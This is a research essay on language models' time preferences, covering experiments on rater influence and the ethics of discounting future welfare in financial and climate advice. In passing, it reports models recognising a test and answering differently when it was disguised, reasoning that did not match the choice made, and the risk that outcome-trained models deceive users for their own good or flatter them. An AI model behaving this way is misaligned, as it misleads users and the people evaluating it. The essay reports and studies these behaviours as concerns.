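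Wang and colleagues also gave models a standard 13-question test of risk tolerance. With neutral prompts, versions trained to follow instructions were slightly more cautious than the base versions (25.6 against 27.8 for Llama 3.1 8B). The versions differed more in their response to cautious and aggressive prompts, which moved the base version's score between 21 and 31 and the instruction-trained version's between 15 and 42. If patience behaves the same way, further training might affect a model's default advice less than how well it adapts when users describe their own priorities.

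Adapting to the user may also be a better goal than finding the perfect rater pool. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues that when users differ or their aims may change, it is often better to train a model to predict accurately and apply preferences only when a decision is made. For the payday loan, the model would estimate what the user will owe and how likely the landlord is to wait, and the user would decide how much next month matters. Gans accepts that building preferences into training can be better when people struggle to use the information themselves, as someone facing eviction tomorrow might.

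A prompt can also state the time preference directly. *EconEvals* (2025) tested whether models could make choices for a user according to a stated interest rate. Few people know their own discount rate, though, so a chatbot would usually have to infer it or use its default.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained separate copies of one model on feedback from patient and impatient raters and compared the copies' advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the discount rates of finished models, so their results don't establish whether those rates came from raters or internet text.

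Audits of feedback data haven't measured how raters weigh the present against the future either. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labeled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's early dataset with the human values they reflected, but none of its seven categories concerned time preference. Information seeking was the most common at 37%, while well-being and peace made up 6%. The audit covered both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected, so it shows which values came up in the data rather than which ones raters favored. Someone could repeat it for time preference by finding comparisons in which one answer offers relief sooner and the other a larger benefit later, then counting how often raters chose each.

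The cheapest experiment would use artificial raters first, as Wang and colleagues did for risk with models small enough for a university to train. Researchers could generate comparisons from two formulas, with annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and train copies of a model on different mixtures. If the mathematics above is right, the models' advice should flip when roughly 44% of the comparisons come from the patient formula, and a model trained on an even mixture should seem present-biased.

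That would show whether training can transmit time preferences, but not whether real ratings reflect them strongly enough to matter. To test this, researchers would need to measure raters' patience. Datasets such as PRISM already record which participant gave each rating, so it might be enough to contact the participants again, ask them to choose between money now and money later, and train one model on ratings from the more patient half and another on ratings from the less patient half. The test questions should be close calls, because both models would give the same advice if the later benefit were large enough to persuade even the impatient raters.

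## What time preferences language models show

Researchers have tested finished models for time preference since 2023, and their results conflict. Early studies mostly found models less patient than people, while several later ones found them more patient. Some of the change is probably real, but much of it comes from how researchers ask the questions and which people they use for comparison. None of the studies can separate raters' influence from that of internet text, instructions or a model's skill at arithmetic.

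### How to test a model's patience

The Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people, has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. Each choice has a break-even discount rate, k, at which the two sums are equally attractive. It is about 0.0004 per day for $80 today or $85 in 157 days, and about 0.25 for $31 today or $85 in a week. Someone who takes the money today in the first choice but waits in the second must have a k between those two values. The person's score is the k that best fits all 27 answers. The score is fairly coarse because the questions cover only nine levels of k, each with small, medium and large sums.

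Researchers can also look for indifference points by varying the later sum until the model switches its choice. If a model takes $1,000 now over $1,400 in a year but waits for $1,500, its choices imply that money a year away is worth roughly 69% of its face value. Repeating this at other delays produces a discount curve. This takes far more questions than the Kirby test, but fatigue isn't a concern with a model.

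When researchers give the Global Preference Survey to a model, they ask it to answer as a particular real respondent, then compare its answers with that person's. This tests how well the model predicts other people's patience, which may have little to do with how it answers by default.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that, with annual interest of 5% to 200%. GPT-4 chose to wait only 16% of the time and GPT-3.5 22%. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait at 200% than at 5%, so no discount rate can describe its choices. When GPT-4 chose between dollar amounts in English, its answers implied an annual discount rate of 119%, compared with 4% to 30% for people in earlier research.

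*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse. The study had GPT-3.5 Turbo make budget decisions about risk, time, other people and food. The model's choices were more consistent than people's and implied more patience, according to the International Economic Association's piece of the same title. A model whose answers to either-or questions don't change with interest rates may therefore respond to those rates when it divides a budget.

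Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, first checked whether nine models preferred some money to none and valued it less the longer it was delayed. The three that passed then chose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. All three discounted more steeply than human subjects did.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted its indifference points closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better.

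Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 now. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. The medians for 53 countries and the seven models together were $200 and $1,000, so the models looked more patient than people almost anywhere. Erdem and Ashok also report that four models had a yearly discount factor (δ) above 1, meaning they valued later money more than earlier money. This seems inconsistent with their own table. Under their formula, a δ above 1 requires a model's ten-year amount to be lower than its one-year amount, but the lowest ten-year median ($150) is well above the highest one-year median ($110).

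*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested whether twelve models would change their choices when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The choices involved sums of around 20 cents and delays of up to four weeks. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted substantially in the instructed direction. GPT-4o shifted slightly in the opposite direction, and its answers to the same question varied so much that the researchers likened models of this kind to random number generators. Mazeika and colleagues had found a smooth curve for GPT-4o, which suggests that its apparent time preference depends heavily on the test.

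In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to four models. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day, and Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all had a rate of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human controls. The identical scores of models from three companies probably reflect the questionnaire's coarse scale.

These rates would usually make a model reject the payday loan. At a k of 0.0025, the $345 repayment is equivalent to about $333 today, more than the $300 received. The human controls, however, would find the loan slightly attractive.

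Rios-Sialer and colleagues then searched, for each question, for the sum at which each model switched its choice, and Qwen3-4B's median k rose to 0.018. At that rate, the repayment is equivalent to only $276, so the loan looks like a good deal. Qwen3-4B is therefore about five times as patient as the human controls on the first test but slightly less patient than them on the second.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a different kind of test and found that models were very impatient. The models played an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and is offered one permanent job each day. Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and every job is equally likely to pay $150 or $250 a day. A worker who rejects $150 gives up $50 today for an even chance of earning $100 more every day from tomorrow, which is worthwhile only if their daily discount factor is above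 0.5. Cook and colleagues estimated average discount factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 from the offers the models accepted.

If those are daily factors, as the job-search prompt implies, they are hard to believe. At 0.8 per day, $100 in a week is worth $21 now. The prompt also told the models to maximize their lifetime income, so a perfect player would discount only for the stated chance of death. The low estimates may mostly reflect models settling too early in a difficult problem.

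*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) tested how well models predict people's answers on a much larger scale. Eight models answered the Global Preference Survey in the role of about 70,000 real respondents, using each person's demographics, location and local language. The models' answers modestly matched the respondents' own and reproduced many of the survey's differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, but their country averages matched the real ones poorly. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a model to estimate how patient their users are in a country such as Kenya.

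### Patient compared with which people

Much of the apparent shift from impatient to patient models comes from the use of different human benchmarks. Goli and Singh compared GPT-4 with people whose annual discount rates were 4% to 30%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared their models with people who discounted the future far more steeply, with a discount parameter k of 0.013 per day. The table expresses the main results as the value today of $100 received in six months.

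| Who or what | Published result | Value today of $100 in six months |
|---|---|---|
| People in Goli and Singh's benchmark for dollars | 4% to 30% a year | $88 to $98 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 119% a year | $68 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2026 | k = 0.0025 per day | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, 2026 | k = 0.0016 per day | $77 |
| Human controls for the Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | $30 |

GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen3-4B in 2026 valued the $100 almost equally, yet one study called its model impatient and the other called its model patient. The comparison is rough because the sums and formulas differ, and people discount small sums like those in the Kirby questionnaire more steeply than large ones. But the two groups of people differed much more than the two models did.

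Language models may still have become more patient. The models Erdem and Ashok tested typically valued $100 now the same as about $105 in a year, which would make $100 in six months worth about $98 now. That is much more patient than GPT-4 in 2023. But Erdem and Ashok asked an open question, while Goli and Singh offered two options, and that alone could explain the difference.

### Why one model gives different answers

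Goli and Singh repeated their test in 22 languages. GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time in Malay but only 5% in Russian. It chose to wait slightly more often in languages that can describe the future without a special tense, such as German and Mandarin, a pattern some researchers have also found in people. Raters probably did not cause these differences, because a mostly English-speaking pool like InstructGPT's is unlikely to have taught a model to answer differently in each language. The training text in each language is a more likely cause, although GPT also translated the prompts and may have changed their tone.

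Personas have inconsistent effects. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient, its Kirby score rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041, a smaller increase than the near doubling seen in people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models*, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini became less patient when told they were living through a disaster and more patient when given the role of finance minister. No model changed its answers when told it lived in Iran, the US or Europe. In Cook and colleagues' job-search test, detailed personas explained at most 6% of the variation in any model's answers.

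Asking a model to write out its reasoning can make it more or less patient. GPT-4 chose to wait 34.5% of the time when Goli and Singh asked it to think step by step, about twice as often as without reasoning. But Qwen3-4B's explanations tended to repeat that immediate money was useful for needs and opportunities, and it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. It also gave inflation as a reason not to wait for $85. Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin patient, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

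In some cases the reasoning had little to do with the answer. Answering as the heroin patient, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 at once instead of $924 later, and took the $47. It gave nearly the same argument when the later sum was $925, but chose to wait. A developer who read only the explanations would misjudge the model's time preference.

Models may also recognize the test. Cook and colleagues found that many identified the job-search problem as a standard one from economics. When the researchers disguised it as a decision about selling an asset, most of the models became less patient, so knowing the textbook answer may have made them look more patient. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 instead became more patient when the problem was disguised. The Kirby questionnaire is also widely available online, often with its scoring rules, and nobody seems to have checked how much that affects models' scores.

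The order of the options can create an apparent time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later money 94% of the time when that option came second, but only 17% when it came first. Its overall rate of 55% could therefore be mistaken for mild patience. Order affected Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 much less, and both usually chose the later money either way.

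Rios-Sialer and colleagues then added a deadline of one to five years, so that only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The largest commercial models nearly always chose the $20,000. When the deadline was two years away, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time, which doesn't show patience because the money would arrive eight years too late. The user with the rent problem needs a model that takes into account when each option will pay out before it weighs the present against the future.

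*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. Cues that presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The test didn't involve delays, but a chatbot could easily treat the same question about debt differently depending on whether the user says "I deserve a holiday" or "I need a break".

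Most of these tests also have a model choose for itself or for a character, while users ask for advice. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to risk and loss changed differently when it played a teenager or a senior citizen than when it advised one. If the same is true of patience, a Kirby score is a poor predictor of a model's advice about a payday loan.

### Whether a hyperbolic curve shows concern for the long term

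Mazeika and colleagues argue that hyperbolic discounting places greater weight on long-term outcomes, so its emergence in larger models implies that these models put considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discounter does give more weight to the distant future than an exponential one, if the two agree about next month. But a model can discount hyperbolically and still give the future little weight overall.

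Someone with a hyperbolic k of 0.013 per day values $1,000 in five years at about $40, while someone who discounts exponentially at 5% a year values it at $784. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight only to payments more than about 130 years away. The GPT-4o data stop at five years, so the claim about the long term extrapolates far beyond them.

An adviser that discounted hyperbolically might also tell a user to start saving next year, then give the same advice a year later.

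The hyperbolic curve may not describe a single attitude. Averaging answers that each imply a different constant discount rate also produces a hyperbolic shape, as it does for a mixed pool of raters, and Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to find each indifference point. They also excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the finding that fit improves with model size applies only to the models that remained. All the choices were about money, so they can't show how much weight a model would give to people born in 2126.

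### How models represent time internally

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 36 layers. At one layer, a classifier distinguished short-term from long-term options with 99% accuracy. They then copied activity from one prompt into the processing of another to see which parts of the network changed the model's choice. The parts with the largest effect were in the second half of the network, especially around layer 24.

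The model's internal activity represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model begins its answer, this range becomes a nearly binary signal for sooner or later. This may help explain why a model can represent the difference between two years and ten and still miss a deadline.

Adding a "long-term" direction to the model's activations multiplied its odds of favoring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The best layers for changing the choice were several layers earlier than the best layer for reading it. Adding the direction more strongly made the model's text worse.

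Patience and risk tolerance may be linked inside language models. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found an internal direction that runs from risk aversion to risk seeking. When they pushed models towards risk seeking, the models' discount rates fell, meaning they became more patient. In people, according to Leng and Nguyen, the risk-averse tend to be more patient. A developer who trained a model to give more cautious investment advice might therefore accidentally make it less patient.

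None of this shows where a time preference came from, since training on text and training on ratings both change the same network. Researchers could look for these directions in a model before and after it is trained on ratings. If the direction for patience already existed and the model's position along it barely changed, the preference probably didn't come from raters.

### What the results say about raters

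Erdem and Ashok make the most direct claim about raters. When they grouped models and countries by their answers to 14 financial questions, Tanzania was the only country in the same group as the models. They suggest this could be because AI companies hire East Africans to rate answers and label toxic text.

The evidence for this is weak. The dimension that separates Tanzania and the models from other countries comes mostly from questions about risk, while the two main questions about time contribute to a different dimension. If East African raters had passed on their time preferences, we would expect the models to be impatient, since people in sub-Saharan Africa are less patient than the world average in the Global Preference Survey. But Erdem and Ashok's models were more patient than almost every country. With 53 countries in the comparison, it is also possible that one resembles the models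 by chance.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that psychologists use to reveal biases in human preferences, and found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 answered one of six questions as humans tend to, Claude 3 Haiku three and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. Bini and colleagues suspect that this is partly because advanced models rely more on human feedback. But those models also learned from more text, and the study can't separate the two effects.

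Cook and colleagues suggest that feedback makes models impatient because users like a quick, complete answer without many follow-up questions. This could happen even if every rater were financially secure. The preference would be about conversations rather than money, and it's not obvious that a model would apply it to advice about debt.

Pretraining text alone could explain much of the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different developers had increasingly similar preferences over hundreds of outcomes, and they think overlapping pretraining data is a driving factor. If each company's raters had a strong influence, we might expect the models to differ more, though companies may share vendors and rater guidelines. Three versions of Qwen3-4B with different later training also behaved similarly, all choosing the ten-year payment at least 96% of the time when there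 was no deadline. This is only weak evidence for the role of pretraining, because scores that close to 100% leave little room for differences.

A specification that asks a model to consider users' long-term interests might also make it choose the later payment, even in a survey. Comparing models trained with and without such a document would show how large this effect is.

Arithmetic skill is a particularly plausible explanation for Erdem and Ashok's results. The median of their models' ten-year answers was $259, which is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% interest. The highest answer, $310, is what it becomes at 12%. The models seem to have calculated a return instead of expressing a preference for getting money earlier. Arithmetic skill could also explain why GPT-4 responded to interest rates while GPT-3.5 ignored them.

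Arithmetic can't fully explain the models' answers, though. At a k of 0.0016, a model is indifferent between $100 now and $116 in 100 days, so it would turn down a guaranteed return of up to about 72% a year. A model that only compared each offer with a savings account would choose the later reward on nearly every Kirby question.

Comparing a base model, which has learned only from text, with later versions of the same model would narrow down where its patience comes from. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its developer, AllenAI, publishes checkpoints from training. Researchers could give each version the same choices, with the options in both orders, and record the probability it assigns to each option, since a base model may not follow an instruction to pick one. If the base model were already patient, raters couldn't have created that patience. If patience appeared when the model learned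 to imitate written answers, the writers or their instructions would be more likely sources. If it appeared only after training on comparisons, the raters could be the source, but so could the prompts or rating guidelines.

### An experiment that would isolate the raters

To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to vary the raters and keep everything else the same. They could measure the patience of about 680 people, preferably on several occasions, and recruit the most patient third and the least patient third, about 226 people each. The two groups should match as closely as possible in education, country and pay, because any of these could otherwise explain a difference between the groups.

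Both pools of raters would compare the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Most pairs would be about loans, jobs or diets, with one answer offering relief sooner and the other a larger benefit later. The two answers should be similar in length and tone, and neither should be clearly better. A few pairs should involve no trade-off over time, such as two versions of an email.

Suppose 50% of the impatient pool's ratings and 55% of the patient pool's ratings favor the later benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each pool needs

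(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent ratings. Ratings from one person aren't independent, however. If each rater gives 20 and those ratings correlate at 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 4,500. That is 226 raters giving 20 ratings each.

More ratings per person can't make up for having too few raters. At the same correlation of 0.1, 40 raters provide the equivalent of at most 400 independent ratings (40/0.1), however many each of them gives. A pool the size of InstructGPT's would again be too small.

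A five-point difference would also be quite a small effect. If the patience tests have a reliability of 0.5, the two pools differ by about 1.5 standard deviations in true patience, so the ratings would change by roughly three points per standard deviation. Two typical countries differ by 0.37 standard deviations, so recruiting the pool from one instead of the other would change the ratings by only about one point.

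The researchers would next train several copies of one starting model on each pool's ratings, changing only the random elements of training. They would need several because two models trained on identical ratings can still differ. With five copies per pool, the probability that every model from the patient pool would turn out more patient than every model from the impatient pool by chance is 1 in 252. The models should take the Kirby questionnaire and advise users like the one who is $300 short on rent, since their survey answers may not match their advice.

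If the pools' ratings didn't differ, raters' own patience would have little effect on the advice they prefer, at least under those instructions. If the ratings differed but the models didn't, training would have removed the difference. If both differed, raters' patience would probably be the cause, because the models would share the same pretraining text, instructions and initial arithmetic skill. But a similar gap in the email comparisons would suggest that the pools differed in something other than patience.

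## Whose time preferences ought to count

When a model advises someone about their own life, that person's considered priorities have the best claim to count. People's impatience with their own money is a poor guide to decisions that affect people not yet born, so the company training the model has to choose a standard for those decisions and defend it. Raters' own time preferences have a weaker claim in both cases, although poor raters may know things about debt that the company would be unwise to filter out.

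### Four possible answers

The best argument for using the raters' own preferences is that some raters have lived through the problem. Someone who has had to choose between paying rent late and taking a costly loan may judge the payday loan answers better than a well-paid specification author who never has. But nobody picked the raters to speak for users, and they bear none of the consequences. If a company changed vendors, its model's advice about loans could also change, for reasons unrelated to borrowers.

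A representative sample of the public has more legitimacy, because everyone affected by the model has an equal chance of being consulted. This is a strong argument for letting the public decide what any chatbot must tell a borrower, but a weaker one for letting the public decide whether a particular person should borrow. Even if 60% of adults would turn down the payday loan, a user facing eviction may have good reason to take it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object more generally that people's combined preferences may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable.

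Following each user's own time preference avoids this problem. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) defends this approach using preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by whether people get what they prefer. Wanting a benefit sooner may be irrational, but so is caring whether a basketball team wins, and we don't usually override that preference. But it is hard to decide which of a user's preferences to follow. For example, a present-biased borrower wants a loan tonight but planned last month to avoid such loans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what aligning a model with one person means when that person's preferences conflict or change.

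They would instead align a model with the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. We already expect something like this of human financial advisers, who should state the fee and ask about the client's next paycheck no matter how impatient they are themselves. But whoever writes the standard may present their own priorities as ethics, a danger economists have argued about for twenty years.

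### What interest rates can tell us

In 2006, a review for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Its conclusion depended heavily on the discount rate, which economists often calculate as

discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which we discount people's welfare only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Stern set ρ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. With an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%.

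Stern's approach is prescriptive, because he argued for ρ on ethical grounds. The economist William Nordhaus prefers a descriptive approach, which infers the rate from how people and markets behave, and his long-term rate is 4.5%. Preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $12 billion at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus accused Stern's team of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" (quoted in Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, *Discounting disentangled*, 2018).

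Nordhaus (2006) calculates in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's assumptions would justify giving up 15% of one year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to prevent a loss of 0.01% of output a year starting in 2200. He also objects that Stern asks people who consume an average of $7,600 a year to sacrifice for people in 2200 who would consume $81,000 even after severe climate damage. These are good reasons to examine the consequences of a low rate before adopting it. But the second objection is about wealth, which the ηg term in the discount rate already covers, so it gives no reason to discount people's welfare because they live later.

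Market returns also can't reveal how impatient people are unless we already know η. In Nordhaus's example, the return on capital is 5% and growth is 2%. If η is 1, ρ must be 3%, but if η is 2.5, ρ must be zero, and both pairs fit the data equally well. He then lowered ρ to 0.1% in his own climate model and raised η so that the model still matched the market. The best carbon price for 2005 hardly changed, rising from about $17 to $20 per ton. When he lowered ρ alone, it rose to $159. This supports his point that a near-zero ρ needn't lead to drastic emissions cuts, but it also means that ordinary interest rates don't prove that people care less about later generations.

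Another reason interest rates are a poor guide to ethics is that people mostly save for themselves and their families, and those with more money have more influence on the market. Raters' choices about their own money are no better a guide.

Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what rate governments should use for projects lasting more than a century. About 180 gave figures. Their median rate was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. They agreed much less about ρ, the rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, and the mean was 1.1%. On average, the economists thought ethical questions should get 62% of the weight in setting the discount rate and market returns 38%. The researchers estimated that an economist who relied only on ethics would recommend a rate 2 percentage points lower than one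 who relied only on markets.

So most of the people who know the market evidence best don't think it settles the question. Their median ρ of 0.5% can't settle it either, since experts can share a mistake, but it is much lower than the rate implied by how people discount their own money. At 0.5%, one life today counts as much as 1.6 lives a century from now, compared with 475 at the higher rate.

### Whether later lives count for less

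Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified with relevant publications, 29 replied and only 14 gave a figure for ρ. The philosophers' median ρ was 0.075%, far below the economists' 0.5%, but their median overall discount rate was slightly higher, at 2.4%. They also had a higher median η, which raises that rate if later generations are richer.

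The case for a ρ of zero starts from impartiality. A headache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, so its date seems an arbitrary reason to care less about it. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, illustrates arbitrary preferences with Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than with anesthetic on a Monday. Yet Podgorski thinks it is hard to show that Garfield is irrational. David Hume held that reason can't condemn a desire unless it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their ends, and Garfield's desire does neither. This defense may work for Garfield's own pain, but it wouldn't entitle him to schedule a stranger's surgery the same way, so it does little to justify discounting other people's welfare.

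The economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument, about a person who could live either in this century or in the next, would be slightly better off in the next, and would affect nobody else. The later life is surely better, but at a ρ of 1%, a life that begins 100 years later would have to be 2.7 times as good to count equally.

The most promising reply appeals to partiality. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, so perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of people born in 500 years. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship" in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* (his 𝛿 is the ρ above). In a talk on the same subject, he traces the idea to several economists, including Kenneth Arrow, and quotes Stern's view that it is the only ethical argument for a positive rate "that has some traction". Mogensen also argues that the idea's apparent limitations largely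 disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community.

Even if he is right, a company couldn't find the rate by measuring how people spend their own money, because a parent who runs up credit card debt may still care a great deal about their grandchildren. A chatbot also has no descendants, and it advises people with different loyalties, so any partiality it showed would have to come from the user or the public.

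Other defenders of discounting worry about how much a zero rate would demand. Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require us to save more than two-thirds of our income for later generations. *Positive Social Time Preference*, a book chapter, argues that a zero rate has absurd or extremely radical implications if taken literally. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that our moral concern should decline over time for practical reasons, such as our special duties to particular people.

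These are better arguments against unlimited sacrifice than against counting later people equally. Someone can refuse to give two-thirds of their income to strangers abroad without believing those strangers' lives matter less. Stern (2013), in *Ethics equity and the economics of climate change. Paper 2*, finds little support in ethical principles for discriminating by date of birth, and on balance this seems right. A small ρ is still reasonable to account for the risk of extinction. At 0.1% a year, it implies about a 10% chance that nobody will be alive in a century to benefit.

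### Waiting for one's own benefits

An adviser has less reason to overrule people's impatience about their own lives, because the person who gives up the later benefit also gets relief now. Marginal Revolution points out that within one life, the preference for sooner benefits belongs to someone. Between generations, some people gain and others lose, so no single person's preference can justify the trade.

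Some philosophers think people should be neutral about time even within their own lives. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends zero discounting as the standard. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers what he takes to be the best argument for discounting, roughly that "there is less of you around" in the distant future to enjoy any benefits. He thinks the usual version of this argument supports only a kind of discounting that others could exploit. The argument would also do little to justify our borrower's discounting, since hardly anyone becomes a different person in two weeks.

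Impatient choices also risk predictable regret. Suppose a borrower values next month's welfare at half of today's. They would accept relief worth 10 now in exchange for a loss of 15 next month, because that loss feels like 7.5 today. Next month, they may see that they gave up 15 for 10 and wish they hadn't. A model can warn them about this and still let them decide.

### Whether to correct for poor raters' impatience

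If poor raters bias a model towards the present, that bias may be a sound response to circumstances, though people who worry about it often assume it is a mistake. Most of what looks like impatience among people short of money probably reflects a need for cash, and a rater who has felt that need may recognize it in a user.

The payday loan can be the better choice even for someone who doesn't discount the future at all. Suppose paying the rent late would cost the user $100 in penalties and trouble. The loan costs $45 if they repay it on time. If they can't, suppose they pay that fee five times before clearing the debt, for a total of $225.

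| Chance of repaying on time | Expected cost of the loan | Expected cost of paying late | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $63 | $100 | Take the loan |
| 69% | about $100 | $100 | Neither |
| 50% | $135 | $100 | Pay the rent late |

A poor rater who prefers the loan answer may be picturing a user with a steady paycheck and a strict landlord. If the company treated that preference as impatience and trained its model to recommend budgeting, such users would pay $100 to avoid an expected cost of $63. The company would be imposing the priorities of people with savings, who rarely face this choice.

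Correction makes more sense if raters would disown their ratings. A rater might favor the loan three days before payday and decide a week later, with money in the bank, that they had just wanted the user's problem to go away. A company could test for this by showing raters their ratings again at another time of the month and asking which ones they stand by. It shouldn't automatically trust the later judgment, because someone who has been paid may have forgotten how urgent the rent felt. It would learn more by also asking raters for their reasons, since "I assumed they would be evicted" is information about the user's problem, but "I was tired of thinking about debt" is a good reason to discard the rating.

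Companies should apply the same test to well-off raters and to the people who write the specifications. A preference for budgeting may come from never having missed a rent payment, and correcting only poor people's preferences would treat rich people's patience as neutral.

Users can also disown their choices, which creates a temptation to steer them. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to judge advice by its results because people tend to reward answers that feel right. But they recognize that a model trained only on results could learn to deceive people for their own good. They would rule out both this paternalism and sycophancy, which they call "mirror images" because one deceives people to improve outcomes and the other to win approval. A model advising against the loan could stress the cost of extending it, but couldn't exaggerate the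 fee or hide the risk of eviction.

Kazeev and Phan would also use the user's goal to determine which results count. If the user wanted above all to keep the apartment, it would be wrong to judge the advice by the user's bank balance. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness therefore leave it largely to the user whether to put this month or next year first.

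### People who can't rate anything

People born in 2126 can't join a rater pool, and neither can today's young children. Economists have long disagreed about what a democracy owes people who can't vote. Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, whereas Arthur Pigou had thought that it should also act as a trustee for unborn generations. On Marglin's view, a representative pool could settle how a model discusses a carbon tax, but on Pigou's, even that pool would leave out many of the people with most at stake. The companies' public consultations also leave these people out, as would the negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

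Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest one way to keep a group from being neglected. They imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it records how often each friend has eaten at a place they like. It then multiplies all these numbers together, treating each friend at each checkpoint as a separate person. This penalizes neglect, since benefits of 9 and 1 for two people give a score of 9, while benefits of 5 each give 25.

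Klassen and colleagues mention generations only briefly, but a company could treat future people as another group in the calculation. Someone would have to estimate how well those people would fare, and the estimate could easily favor whoever made it. Friends can take turns choosing restaurants, but this doesn't work for generations because people alive now may make irreversible choices before the next generation gets its turn.

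A company could instead appoint trustees to judge answers on behalf of future people, much as Wales has a commissioner for future generations. This would at least make someone responsible for asking what future people would want. However, future people cannot dismiss a trustee who gets this wrong, so the trustees' reasoning should be public.

A model may not need to choose a single discount rate to answer a voter's question about climate policy. Suppose a program would cost $100 billion now and prevent $1 trillion of damage in a century. The model can explain that the program's benefits exceed its cost at any rate below about 2.3% a year, and that the right rate depends partly on how much richer people will be by then. It can add that we can't learn from markets how much those people's welfare matters. The voter could then see where they disagree with someone who opposes the program.

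### What each remedy would fix

The proposed remedies address different problems, so a company should find out what is wrong before choosing one.

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit different raters | A pool whose circumstances differ from users' | Early ratings, and the absence of future people |
| Reweight existing ratings | The same mismatch, without new hiring | Groups with few or no raters |
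| Have raters judge later outcomes | Advice that sounds good but turns out badly | How much next year should count |
| Personalize advice | A default that suits few users | Conflicts within one user, and effects on other people |
| Write an explicit rule | Hidden or accidental choices about time | Disagreement with the authors |

Recruiting different raters makes sense only if their preferences have a better claim to count than those of the old raters. Replacing poor raters with rich ones to get patient ratings would assume that patient preferences ought to count more, which is the question at issue. A pool that resembles the people who ask the AI about debt, including those who are short of money, would be easier to defend.

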